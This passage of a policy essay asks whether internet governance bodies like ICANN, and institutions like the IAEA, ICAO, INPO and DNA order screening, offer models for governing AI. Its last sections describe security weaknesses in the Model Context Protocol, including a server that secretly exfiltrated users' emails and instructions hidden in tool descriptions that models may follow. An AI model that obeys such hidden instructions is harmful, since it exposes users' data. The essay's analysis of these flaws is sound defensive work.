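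Trust can still help a body restrain people. According to Jongen and Scholte, people who regard an institution as legitimate tend to follow its rules even when doing so hurts their immediate interests, which would be very valuable in an AI race. But their surveys measured attitudes, not what people did when ICANN gave them an order that was expensive to follow. A registrar might trust ICANN because ICANN has seldom given it such an order.

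Multistakeholder bodies in other industries have more experience with companies that profit from breaking the rules. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that spent a decade studying such bodies, examined 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies in fields such as forestry, palm oil and clothing. It concluded in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) that the initiatives had been useful for learning, dialogue and building trust between companies and their critics, but had not been effective at holding companies to account for abuses, protecting the people affected or getting them a remedy.

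These industries resemble an AI race more than the domain name system does. A clothing company can save money by buying from an unsafe factory, much as a developer can gain by skipping a safety test. So it is worrying that the initiatives built trust but did little to restrain companies. But ICANN's contracts are stronger than many voluntary certification schemes, so an AI body with a similar chokepoint might do better than the bodies MSI Integrity studied.

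The survey of leaders included two schemes that try to restrain profitable conduct. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, scored 1.6 out of 3, and the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, scored 1.4. Both were below ICANN's 1.7. Two cases are weak evidence, but Jongen and Scholte also suggest treating ICANN as a special case that shows how much legitimacy a multistakeholder body can gain after years of effort.

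### Could the 1990s happen again?

Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society who also serves on ICANN's nominating committee, believes ICANN succeeded because of unusually good circumstances. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (2026), he describes them with a Chinese saying about the right time, the right place and the right people. The commercial internet was just beginning, the American government wanted to hand over the internet's administration, and the engineers who had built the network were ready to take over. Domain names also had to be unique, which let ICANN charge for them and use the money to support open participation.

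Mok sees no such conditions in AI. People once aspired to "one world, one Internet", but he doubts that any sane person wants one AI for the whole world. Users and governments mostly want more competition and choice, and many countries see having their own AI as a way to protect their autonomy, language and culture. He also says the international AI summits held since 2023 have turned into roadshows where host governments look for investment.

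Mok does want AI governance to adopt one thing from the internet, the sharing of power. He sees the multistakeholder model as fundamentally about bottom-up decisions, and in AI he sees only large companies and governments making decisions. When Sophia Bekele, who has written about ICANN's review process, read his article as an argument for using ICANN as a model, he replied that he had argued the opposite. His point was that ICANN had included civil society from the beginning, however imperfectly, and AI governance had not.

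Two months later, Mok's *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (2026) raised the possibility of "regulations with multistakeholder characteristics". Mok suggested testing the idea under Taiwan's AI law, although he acknowledged that Taiwan's system can hardly be called multistakeholder yet. The idea is only a sketch, but it may be the most practical one in this debate. Engineers, companies and civil society could help write the rules, and the state would enforce them.

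ICANN's chief executive, Kurtis Lindqvist, says in AFP's *'Splinternets' threat to be avoided, says web address controller* (2025) that "everything literally is on the table" in governments' talks about AI. The proposals range from an independent body like ICANN to a UN agency, which he says is the same range as in the late 1990s.

Lindqvist and Mok could both be right. The same options may be available again, but governments now see AI as vital to their security and economies, so they are less likely to choose the one that gives power away. Lindqvist did not claim that the ICANN model would work for AI. He also had reason to speak well of it, since he was defending ICANN a month before a UN vote, when some proposals would have ended its management of internet addresses.

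Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor and former ICANN director, reviews earlier international negotiations over information in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN* (2026). A UN conference on freedom of information failed in 1948, as the Cold War was beginning. In the 1970s and 1980s, developing countries sought a new world order for information and communication, but the effort collapsed in a dispute between supporters of media control and supporters of the free flow of information. The World Summit on the Information Society did reach agreement in the early 2000s, when governments increasingly believed that everybody could gain from globalisation. Kleinwächter thinks the great powers have since returned to treating one side's gain as the other's loss.

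His history partly supports Mok's view, because it suggests that agreement depended heavily on the political climate. But Kleinwächter is more hopeful. He was one of the 40 members of the working group behind the UN's definition of internet governance, and he argues that the definition's main elements, including its coverage of technical and political questions together, also suit AI. His first request to the UN was for an agreed definition of AI governance, because people currently use the term to mean different things.

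### Lessons about who takes part

Other writers accept that AI differs from the internet but think policymakers can learn more from internet governance. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, draws three lessons. No government or company can answer all the questions AI raises, so people with different knowledge have to work together. Poorer countries need to take part from the start, or AI will spread as unequally as the internet did. Civil society needs a real say, because it reminds states of human rights and companies of their users. Komaitis spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, so he knows the system well and is probably inclined to value it.

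He says one advantage of the model is that it leaves room for errors, which participants can correct as they learn more. That would help with many AI problems, such as software that treats job applicants unfairly, but not with an existential catastrophe.

Kakkar, Pielemeier and Hickok (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, look for lessons in the World Summit on the Information Society. Pielemeier and Hickok work for the Global Network Initiative, itself a multistakeholder body of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. All three credit the summit with bringing in an unprecedented range of participants and with tying digital policy to development, which gave poorer countries a reason to engage. They also praise it for avoiding a global treaty and for not trying to bring technical standards under UN control. They want the UN to take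 the same approach to AI and build on the Internet Governance Forum instead of starting again.

Kakkar and colleagues also report the persistent criticism that the summit's process produced few tangible results and too little accountability. This weakness may come partly from the restraint they admire, because a process that leaves each government and company to decide for itself can bring in almost everyone but has no obvious way to deal with a participant that ignores the outcome.

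Still, wider participation could help in assessing a danger. A panel drawn from a few rich countries might overlook how people elsewhere would use or misuse a model, and the panel's warnings might have less influence in those places.

### What the word "multistakeholder" hides

In a 2024 keynote published by the Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller objects to the label "multistakeholder". He says the founders of ICANN and the regional registries never used the word, though they often spoke of "privatization", and that IETF participants represented themselves rather than stakeholder groups. In his account, the internet community borrowed the word from UN summits between 2002 and 2005, when governments were challenging ICANN's right to make policy. He argues that it made a radical change sound less threatening, because governments could be told they were stakeholders like everyone else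 when they were really losing their privileged position.

Mueller's main complaint is that the label "multistakeholder" leaves unclear who decides. Any organisation can invite a wide range of people to a meeting and call itself multistakeholder, even if it only consults them. The word also implies that everyone has a reason to cooperate, when many groups do not. He would rather openly describe the internet bodies as a form of self-government by people outside the state, and defend them on that basis.

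This criticism is useful to anyone designing a body to govern AI, because "all stakeholders will take part in safety testing" could mean that outside scientists can block a model's release, or that a company can hear their objections and release it anyway.

Mueller admires the internet bodies but does not want them to take on AI. He thinks a much wider mission would probably ruin their existing work, and he expects a new body to struggle. ICANN was in turmoil for more than a decade, and in 2002 its president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. Mueller thinks AI would be harder still because it has no equivalent of the internet's root zone.

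Incentives came up again at an Internet Governance Forum workshop in June 2025. According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves, and William Drake warned against assuming that the existence of a new technology creates real demand for international rules. There is plainly demand for discussion. Kleinwächter reports that the UN received more than 1,500 written contributions for its first dialogue on AI governance. But holding back a profitable model is a much greater sacrifice than sending in an opinion.

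### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Mok and Mueller attribute much of ICANN's success to circumstances that would be hard to recreate, whereas Komaitis and the Global Network Initiative paper emphasise open and inclusive methods, which a new body could copy. The theory of cooperation favours Mok and Mueller, since operators' reasons for using the shared root zone do not depend on ICANN's openness. Another factual question is whether developers would accept costly limits without compulsion, which will eventually become clear from their conduct.

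Evidence cannot settle the disagreement about who ought to hold power. Mueller worries most about states, which he regards as leading sources of censorship, sabotage and espionage. So someone with his priorities might reject a treaty on AI even if it restrained developers better than a private body could. Mok distrusts both large companies and governments, and asks why people talk more about holding developers responsible than about doing the same for governments and their armies. Komaitis and the Global Network Initiative authors are particularly concerned about people whom companies and governments tend to leave out.

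Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future should probably accept more state power to prevent it than someone who thinks the chance is negligible. Part of the apparent disagreement over values may therefore come from different estimates of the risk, which these writers rarely give.

Participants and practitioners write mainly about inequality, concentrated power, disinformation and human rights, and few of them discuss extinction. At the forum workshop, Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, called for stricter safety standards for high-risk uses of AI, but the examples in the session report are medical diagnosis and financial advice.

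Kleinwächter goes furthest, arguing that AI needs binding rules far more than the internet did, because engineers could run the internet from day to day without high risks. He draws on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's comparison of AI to a knife that can make other knives, which then escape human control. He also considers AI's autonomy a new problem and insists that a human be involved in any decision to kill. Yet his modest procedural proposal to the UN was that the Internet Governance Forum's advisory group and the UN's scientific panel on AI each appoint a liaison to the other.

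These writers' comments therefore don't show whether they would support using the model on an existential risk. Komaitis's view that AI policy needs more voices does not commit him to believing that an open forum could stop a reckless developer. Mueller laughed at the idea that countries with such different interests would agree on common rules for AI, but he was not considering what they might do if they all believed their survival depended on agreeing.

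## How bodies for nuclear, aviation and biological risks are built

Internet bodies seldom deal with anything that can kill thousands of people at once. Other institutions do, and some of them are private.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material under treaties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for international flights. American power companies inspect one another's reactors through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body. Companies that make DNA to order check, mostly voluntarily, for dangerous requests.

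| | IAEA | ICAO | INPO | DNA order screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger | Inspectors measure nuclear material and look for undeclared activity | Expert panels study safety problems | Teams of peers evaluate each plant | Suppliers examine orders and customers |
| Set a binding rule | Yes, for states that sign | Yes, unless a state formally declares a difference | No legal force, but every US plant operator is a member | Mostly voluntary |
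| Check compliance | Inspections, seals and cameras | Audits of national regulators | Regular inspections with grades | Mostly left to each supplier |
| Stop those who refuse | Can report a state to the UN Security Council | Other states can refuse its flights | Relies on peers, insurers and the regulator | Cannot stop a supplier that doesn't screen |
| Act in time in an emergency | Shares information and advises | Leaves it to states to ground aircraft | Alerts other plants but cannot shut one down | A supplier can refuse an order |
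| Why members comply | Treaty duties and fear of sanctions | Their airlines need to land abroad | Shared reputation, insurance and licences | Reputation and some customers' rules |
| Who is outside | A few states, and most activity of the nuclear powers | Military aircraft | Many new reactor companies | Suppliers that have not joined |

### Inspection under a treaty

The IAEA gets its authority from states' promises. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the agency check their nuclear material. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, measure the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The IAEA has no penalties of its own, but if a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which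 can impose sanctions.

In 1992, the IAEA's samples from North Korea contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had produced. A small technical team had caught a state in a false declaration, as inspectors would have to do under any serious agreement on AI. But this did not stop North Korea, which restricted inspectors' access, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

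The agency's worst failure of detection was in Iraq, where it missed a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the work took place at a site that inspectors visited regularly, but they mainly checked the material Iraq had declared. In 1997, the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each country chooses whether to sign one.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian facilities they have offered. An AI agreement with the same exemption could leave out the countries whose companies train the largest models.

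### Standards that decide who may land

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states, which is almost every country. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes how ICAO makes rules, in a chapter by the aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz. Microsoft commissioned the collection while governments were deciding how to regulate its AI products. ICAO's council of 36 states refers a safety problem to a commission of 19 experts, and a technical panel under the commission drafts a standard. If two-thirds of the council approve the draft, it takes effect unless a majority of member states object within three months.

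A country can declare that it will depart from an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard, and ICAO cannot punish it. But other countries can refuse to accept that country's airlines, which would lose their international business if they couldn't land abroad. This gives ICAO's standards a force that most international rules lack.

In 2015, after an audit, ICAO warned publicly that Thailand's regulator had not properly certified the country's airlines. Other states imposed the penalties. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Even with the audit and the penalties, it took more than two years for Thailand to have its airlines recertified and for ICAO to withdraw the warning, in October 2017.

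The system is weak in an emergency because ICAO has no power to ground an aircraft. After one Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all, each country had to decide for itself whether to ground the model. Most waited until after the second crash, and the United States, whose regulator had approved the design, was among the last to act. Many other regulators had relied on that approval. AI regulators that accepted each other's tests would also risk relying on a flawed one.

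The treaty that created ICAO also excludes military aircraft, which governments would not have put under a civilian agency's control. They would probably want the same exemption for military AI.

### How American nuclear plants police each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best available test of whether a private body can manage a catastrophic hazard. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to stricter federal regulation. The power companies founded INPO that December because they had realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others.

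Around 2010, INPO inspected every American nuclear site once every two years. Each inspection team had about twenty people. About a third were permanent staff, another third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants just for that visit. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where it watched how people worked and tested the control room crew on a simulator. INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to require a shutdown.

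Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 power companies in a private room and told them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the executives whose plants had received a 1. Other companies would also lend skilled staff to weak performers.

This kind of peer pressure probably works well on people who meet every year and share a reputation. But INPO also has the backing of two powerful institutions, a mutual insurer and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

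Federal rules require the owner of a reactor to carry about $1 billion in insurance, or equivalent protection, for stabilising and cleaning up the site after an accident. Owners generally buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by power companies. In 2010, the insurer expected its customers to be active members of INPO or to prove that they had equally good oversight elsewhere, and it charged less for plants with top grades. Leaving INPO would therefore have put a company's insurance at risk, and no company ever tried it. Without insurance, a company would have broken the conditions of its licence.

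American law also gives the companies a financial reason to care about the safety of each other's plants. If an accident causes more damage than the owner's liability insurance covers, every company may have to contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor it runs, even if the public doesn't blame that company for the accident.

### When the private inspectors had an effect

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where some operators slept on the job. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, returned for more inspections and sent the owner increasingly critical letters. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

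This is impressive for a body that its members own and fund. But INPO had been warning the company for more than two years, and the plant kept running until the NRC used its legal power to shut it down. INPO had the most influence after the shutdown, when the company needed the NRC's permission to restart and INPO's opinion of the plan mattered.

The industry's overall record also improved. According to *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a report by the industry news service World Nuclear News, a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns at the average reactor fell from around seven a year to none. INPO probably wasn't the only cause, because the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island and the companies gained decades of experience.

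These figures also show that safety made money. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An owner who spent money following INPO's advice could hope to earn it back by selling more electricity. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, since customers want reliable products. But INPO's example is much less useful when a test result means that a developer should not sell its best model at all.

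### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, called this the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had let the plant delay a shutdown during which workers would have checked for the cracked tubes that caused the leak.

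The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had little idea how bad conditions at the Davis-Besse plant were. Lochbaum (2016) points out in *Rapid Regulator Response* that, on the same day in April 2002, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top-performing plants and reported how far corrosion had reduced its safety margins.

INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades by then and specialised in spreading lessons from one plant to the rest. Similar corrosion had appeared elsewhere in 1987. A later investigation concluded that the NRC, the owner and the wider industry had all failed to follow up on such experience. Both the public regulator, the NRC, and the private inspection body, INPO, missed a hazard that had been growing for years.

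### What secrecy and success do to the regulator

INPO keeps its reports from the public. Its officials argue that plant workers would be less candid if their mistakes might appear in a newspaper, and that a company facing public criticism would aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. This seems plausible, and some AI developers would probably share more about their failures under the same terms.

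But secrecy gives people living near nuclear plants less chance of learning about safety problems. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found about twelve cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry. One concerned faulty settings on a type of relief valve at three plants.

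GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections at the time. But in 1982 the NRC had cut its special inspections of plant management from ten the year before to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work.

Federal regulators are again tempted to leave more oversight to the industry. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has justified plans for fewer federal inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. A good private inspector can thus give a government a reason to reduce its own oversight, even though the inspector depends on the government's power to close a plant.

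### Will new companies join?

Every American power company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but companies developing new reactors have shown less interest. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The White House wanted these companies to start sustained nuclear reactions by 4 July. One of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

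Some of this reluctance may be temporary. INPO's supplier scheme included eleven companies, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more. Many of the newcomers have only designs on paper, so there is little to inspect yet, and insurers may eventually push them to join. But a former NRC official told Camacho that businesses question any expense that does not directly increase their profits, and that newcomers have not seen INPO's benefits for themselves.

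Frontier AI developers look more like these reactor startups than like the power companies of 1979. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed several reasons why its model might not suit other industries. A single accident transformed the nuclear industry. Its members served different regions and hardly competed, their technology was essentially identical, and they had no trade secrets. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, and no accident has yet threatened to close them all.

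The oil industry considered a similar body after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* supported the idea in principle but warned that collective action by competing oil companies raises antitrust problems, and that the companies would fear exposing private information. An INPO for AI would need legal permission for rivals to discuss safety, and probably a way to inspect a model without sending a competitor's engineers to study it.

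INPO also differs from the internet bodies in that it is not multistakeholder. Chief executives dominate its board, and environmental groups and the neighbours of nuclear plants have no vote. INPO shows that a private body can inspect dangerous facilities thoroughly when insurers and a regulator support it. It provides no evidence that openness helps, and its officials think openness would do harm.

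### Screening orders for DNA

Biology has no equivalent of the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and negotiations to add a system of checks collapsed in 2001. Much of the work of keeping dangerous genetic material away from people who might misuse it therefore falls to the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a shared procedure. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is and refuse orders they cannot justify. No law required this screening. The consortium estimates that its members now have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the International Organization for Standardization issued a standard that covers screening.

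This is a success for voluntary cooperation. Competitors accepted an expense before any known attack forced them to, which the race model would not have predicted. Like the nuclear companies, they may have feared that one scandal would ruin the whole industry. Screening was also fairly cheap, and turning away a handful of customers cost them little.

The checks were less reliable than the membership figures suggest. In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that the researchers thought should have raised an alarm. Some suppliers might defend filling them because the customer was a real organisation. But the consortium had no inspectors who could have found the problem first, and it still has no backing from a regulator comparable to the NRC.

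Suppliers outside the consortium can save money and deliver faster by skipping screening, and a customer with bad intentions needs only one such supplier. Laboratories that buy machines to make their own DNA may also reduce the share of DNA that comes from suppliers at all.

Governments can support screening without taking it over. In 2024, the White House announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers that didn't screen would have lost a large group of customers. But in May 2025, a new president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A private scheme that relies on government purchasing can lose its support when the government changes. INPO's insurance requirement, by contrast, has lasted for decades.

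A clinic or company that takes no federal money would have been free to buy elsewhere anyway. To cover everyone, a government would have to require all DNA sellers to screen orders, and other governments would have to do the same.

### What scholars want to borrow for AI

Researchers on AI governance first asked how many institutions the world needs. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared a single central body with several smaller ones. A central body has more political power and makes it cheaper for poorer countries and civil society to take part. The World Trade Organization, for example, is so powerful that the drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

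When governance is split among separate institutions, one can worsen a problem that another is trying to solve. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of refrigerants that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and its members did not agree to phase them down until 2016. Cihon and colleagues also describe internet governance as scattered across many venues.

Central bodies are slow to build, however, and take longer as their membership grows. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because the most powerful countries can stay out if they find the rules too strict. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that locking in a bad one might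 be worse than having none. They recommended watching whether the existing patchwork organises itself.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, looked more closely at what the institutions would do. The eleven authors included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Duncan Snidal, who had argued in 1985 that different kinds of cooperation problem need different institutions. They described four possible bodies:

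- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring governments and scientists together to assess the technology, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. ICAO and the IAEA are among its models.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI through a partnership of governments and companies.
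- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need to make AI safer.

The Governance Organization comes closest to the five tasks. Ho and colleagues thought it could be either intergovernmental or multistakeholder, and that it might monitor compliance independently or with industry groups. But they warned that international multistakeholder bodies tend to set standards slowly, and suggested that the organization work with faster expert groups. For urgent risks, a few states with frontier developers might have to act first.

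The proposal for an AI organisation borrows ICAO's method of making countries join. States could refuse to import AI from any country the organisation had not certified, or give only participants access to advanced AI and computing resources.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an IAEA for AI, an idea OpenAI's leaders promoted in 2023, and most of those stress its limits. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about the danger in a way they did not after Hiroshima. Some researchers want inspectors to track advanced chips instead, but chips are harder to detect because they do not give off radiation. Publishing a finished model for anyone to download also has no exact nuclear equivalent.

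Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences. Knowing why a nuclear method would fail for AI is informative, and the bold proposals of the 1940s make it easier to take bold proposals about AI seriously. One was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. Other countries are likely to have the same suspicion about any AI agreement that the leading country drafts.

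### Which jobs they leave to open bodies

These authors mostly give multistakeholder bodies the work that depends on expertise. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, companies and civil society can help write standards, support countries that adopt them, share access to AI and do safety research. The scientific commission would be intergovernmental, but with a buffer between its experts and politicians. Cihon and colleagues do not assign tasks to particular bodies, but they expect companies and researchers to contribute technical knowledge and forecasts, and civil society groups to act as watchdogs.

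Some of the domestic proposals in Hatz's review would also let private auditors check how developers manage their companies and protect their systems, provided a public body supervises the auditors. Public inspectors would test the models where safety is most at stake. INPO and the NRC divide their work in a similar way, and this arrangement would need the same protection against a regulator that gradually leaves everything to the private side.

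The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects many overlapping institutions instead of one. Some would admit only governments, while others would include companies and civil society groups as full members. This would let a useful open body start work before the great powers agree on a treaty. But a country or company that disliked a strict body could turn to a more lenient one, and the paper warns that countries may do this.

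### Did the design cause the results?

The body with the best record among the four cases is not necessarily the best model for an AI body, because people design institutions for the problems they face. In Microsoft's collection, the political scientist Julia Morse writes that international organisations exist to solve specific problems of cooperation. ICAO may work well because every country wants safe flights, while the IAEA may struggle because some governments badly want nuclear weapons. Their records might hardly change if the two agencies exchanged rules.

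An institution's strength may also come from a powerful backer. Cihon and colleagues note that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had the support of the United States and may simply have reflected its power. Similarly, some of INPO's apparent authority may come from the NRC.

The nuclear age happened only once, as Hatz notes, so researchers cannot test how a different institution would have handled it. Comparisons within one institution are more useful, because its design stays roughly the same while the problem changes. Two such comparisons suggest that members' incentives matter more than the institution's rules. ICAO has done well on safety, where countries' interests mostly agree. On carbon emissions, where each country gains if others bear the cost, it acted so slowly that the European Union made its own rules for foreign airlines. ICAO's eventual scheme was voluntary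 until the end of 2026, and China and Russia declined to join that phase. INPO offers a similar comparison, since the power companies all belong but most of the startups in the federal programme stayed out.

Design still has some effect. The IAEA's job did not change after 1991, but inspectors with wider access had a better chance of finding what a government was hiding. The chemical industry founded Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Like INPO, the programme relied on peer pressure. In 2000, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American companies in the programme were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it. The programme had no independent inspections at that time and rarely punished anyone, so even an accident that frightened the whole industry was apparently not enough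 without someone to check the work.

American investment banks had even less supervision. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest of them join a voluntary programme in which they assessed much of their own risk. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Of these institutions, only the IAEA has faced a hazard that could end civilisation, and only in part, because its inspections do not limit the arsenals of the largest nuclear powers. American power companies founded INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island, but an AI body would need backing from insurers and governments before any comparable accident.

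## How the same methods are being tried on AI

By December 2026, AI had several governance arrangements, though none had the kind of backing that insurers and a regulator give American nuclear inspectors. The ones that most resemble internet governance deal with how AI systems connect to other software. Developers and governments have kept most of the decisions about severe risks in their own hands.

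### A shared format for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can act as well as answer, for example by searching a database or sending an email. To act, it has to exchange messages with outside tools. If every pair of agent and tool needed its own connection, ten agents and a hundred tools would need a thousand connections. With one shared format, each agent and each tool has to implement the format only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

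The most widely used agent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs a small program called a server, which lists what the tool can do. The agent's software reads the list, the model chooses an action, and the server carries it out and returns the result. OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, began supporting MCP in March 2025, and Bucknall and colleagues report that more than 170,000 tools now work with it.

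Rivals adopted Anthropic's format voluntarily because they gained by using the same format as everyone else, as coordination theory predicts. Official bodies started later. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and the UN's telecommunications agency and a Chinese government institute have also begun work. Bucknall and colleagues warn that formal processes risk losing to faster industry efforts.

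### Who controls the protocol

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. It has since taken in several related projects, including Google's Agent2Agent, a format for messages between agents.

Members of the Agentic AI Foundation pay for different levels of influence. The charter allows only eight platinum members, and the same eight companies have held those places since the start: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board. Gold members share one seat, and silver and associate members, who include universities, have none. Only platinum members appoint people to the technical committee.

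MCP also has its own leadership. Two lead maintainers have the final say for life, and six core maintainers decide technical questions. Each of them works for one of the eight platinum companies.

| | IETF | MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who picks the leaders | A committee drawn at random from experienced participants | The eight companies, and existing leaders by invitation |
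| How contributors can remove a leader | Petition and recall vote | No procedure |
| Who can change the rules | Participants, by rough consensus | Only lead maintainers can propose changes to how MCP is run |

Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the foundation's charter, an increase in the number of platinum members or the admission of new projects during its first three years. Bucknall and colleagues found no such veto in two similar foundations under the Linux Foundation. One of them, which covers cloud software, also has a separate board for organisations that use the software but do not sell it.

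Bucknall and colleagues do not allege abuse, and none of this proves it. A small group can keep a new protocol coherent, and it could add a safeguard without waiting for several thousand people to agree. Dissatisfied contributors are also free to copy the code and start a rival version, but it would have few possible sponsors because most large companies that could support it already back MCP. The network effects that keep operators on ICANN's root zone also protect the people who run MCP, who are much less accountable than the IETF's leaders.

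### Security added late

MCP's designers left much of its security to the people who use it. Under the specification, users must understand and consent to whatever an agent does with their data. Source code scans for servers in the official catalogue were postponed to a later version. One unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked properly through 15 versions, then began secretly sending copies of users' emails to an outside machine.

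The clearest example is authorisation, the step in which a server checks that an agent may use someone's account. In March 2025, MCP added an optional method based on OAuth, an IETF standard that lets an app use an account without having its password. An app normally has to register with a service before using OAuth. Agents often connect to servers they have never used, so MCP relied on a feature that registered them automatically.

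Each server's developer had to build this feature correctly, and many did not know how. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others that tested real servers with authorisation and found a flaw in the automatic registration of 96.6% of them. Some of the flaws let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access. The figure does not measure how many attackers used the flaws, and it excludes servers without authorisation. Since almost all the tested servers were flawed, the design was probably at fault as well as the developers.

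In November 2025, MCP's maintainers moved to a different method but kept automatic registration as a fallback so that older software would still work. Insecure web connections survived for years for the same reason.

Another weakness became known in April 2026. MCP can start a server on the user's computer by passing a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it. The security company OX Security pointed out that anyone who could alter the file could run any program. One proposed fix, starting only verified servers, would have blocked every existing server of this kind until its author published the required information. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that each application's developers should add safeguards.

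Anthropic's reply is defensible, since an attacker who can edit the settings on someone's computer can often do other damage too. But it leaves thousands of developers to each solve a problem that the protocol could solve once, and changing the protocol will break more software as MCP grows. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions exist for a serious backlog of security problems in MCP, though they do not claim that it has one already.

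A better protocol would remove only some of the danger. Attackers can hide instructions in a tool's description, and a model may follow them. Engineers have no reliable defence against this. The models' weaknesses also change with each update, whereas people fall for much the same frauds as they did twenty years ago.

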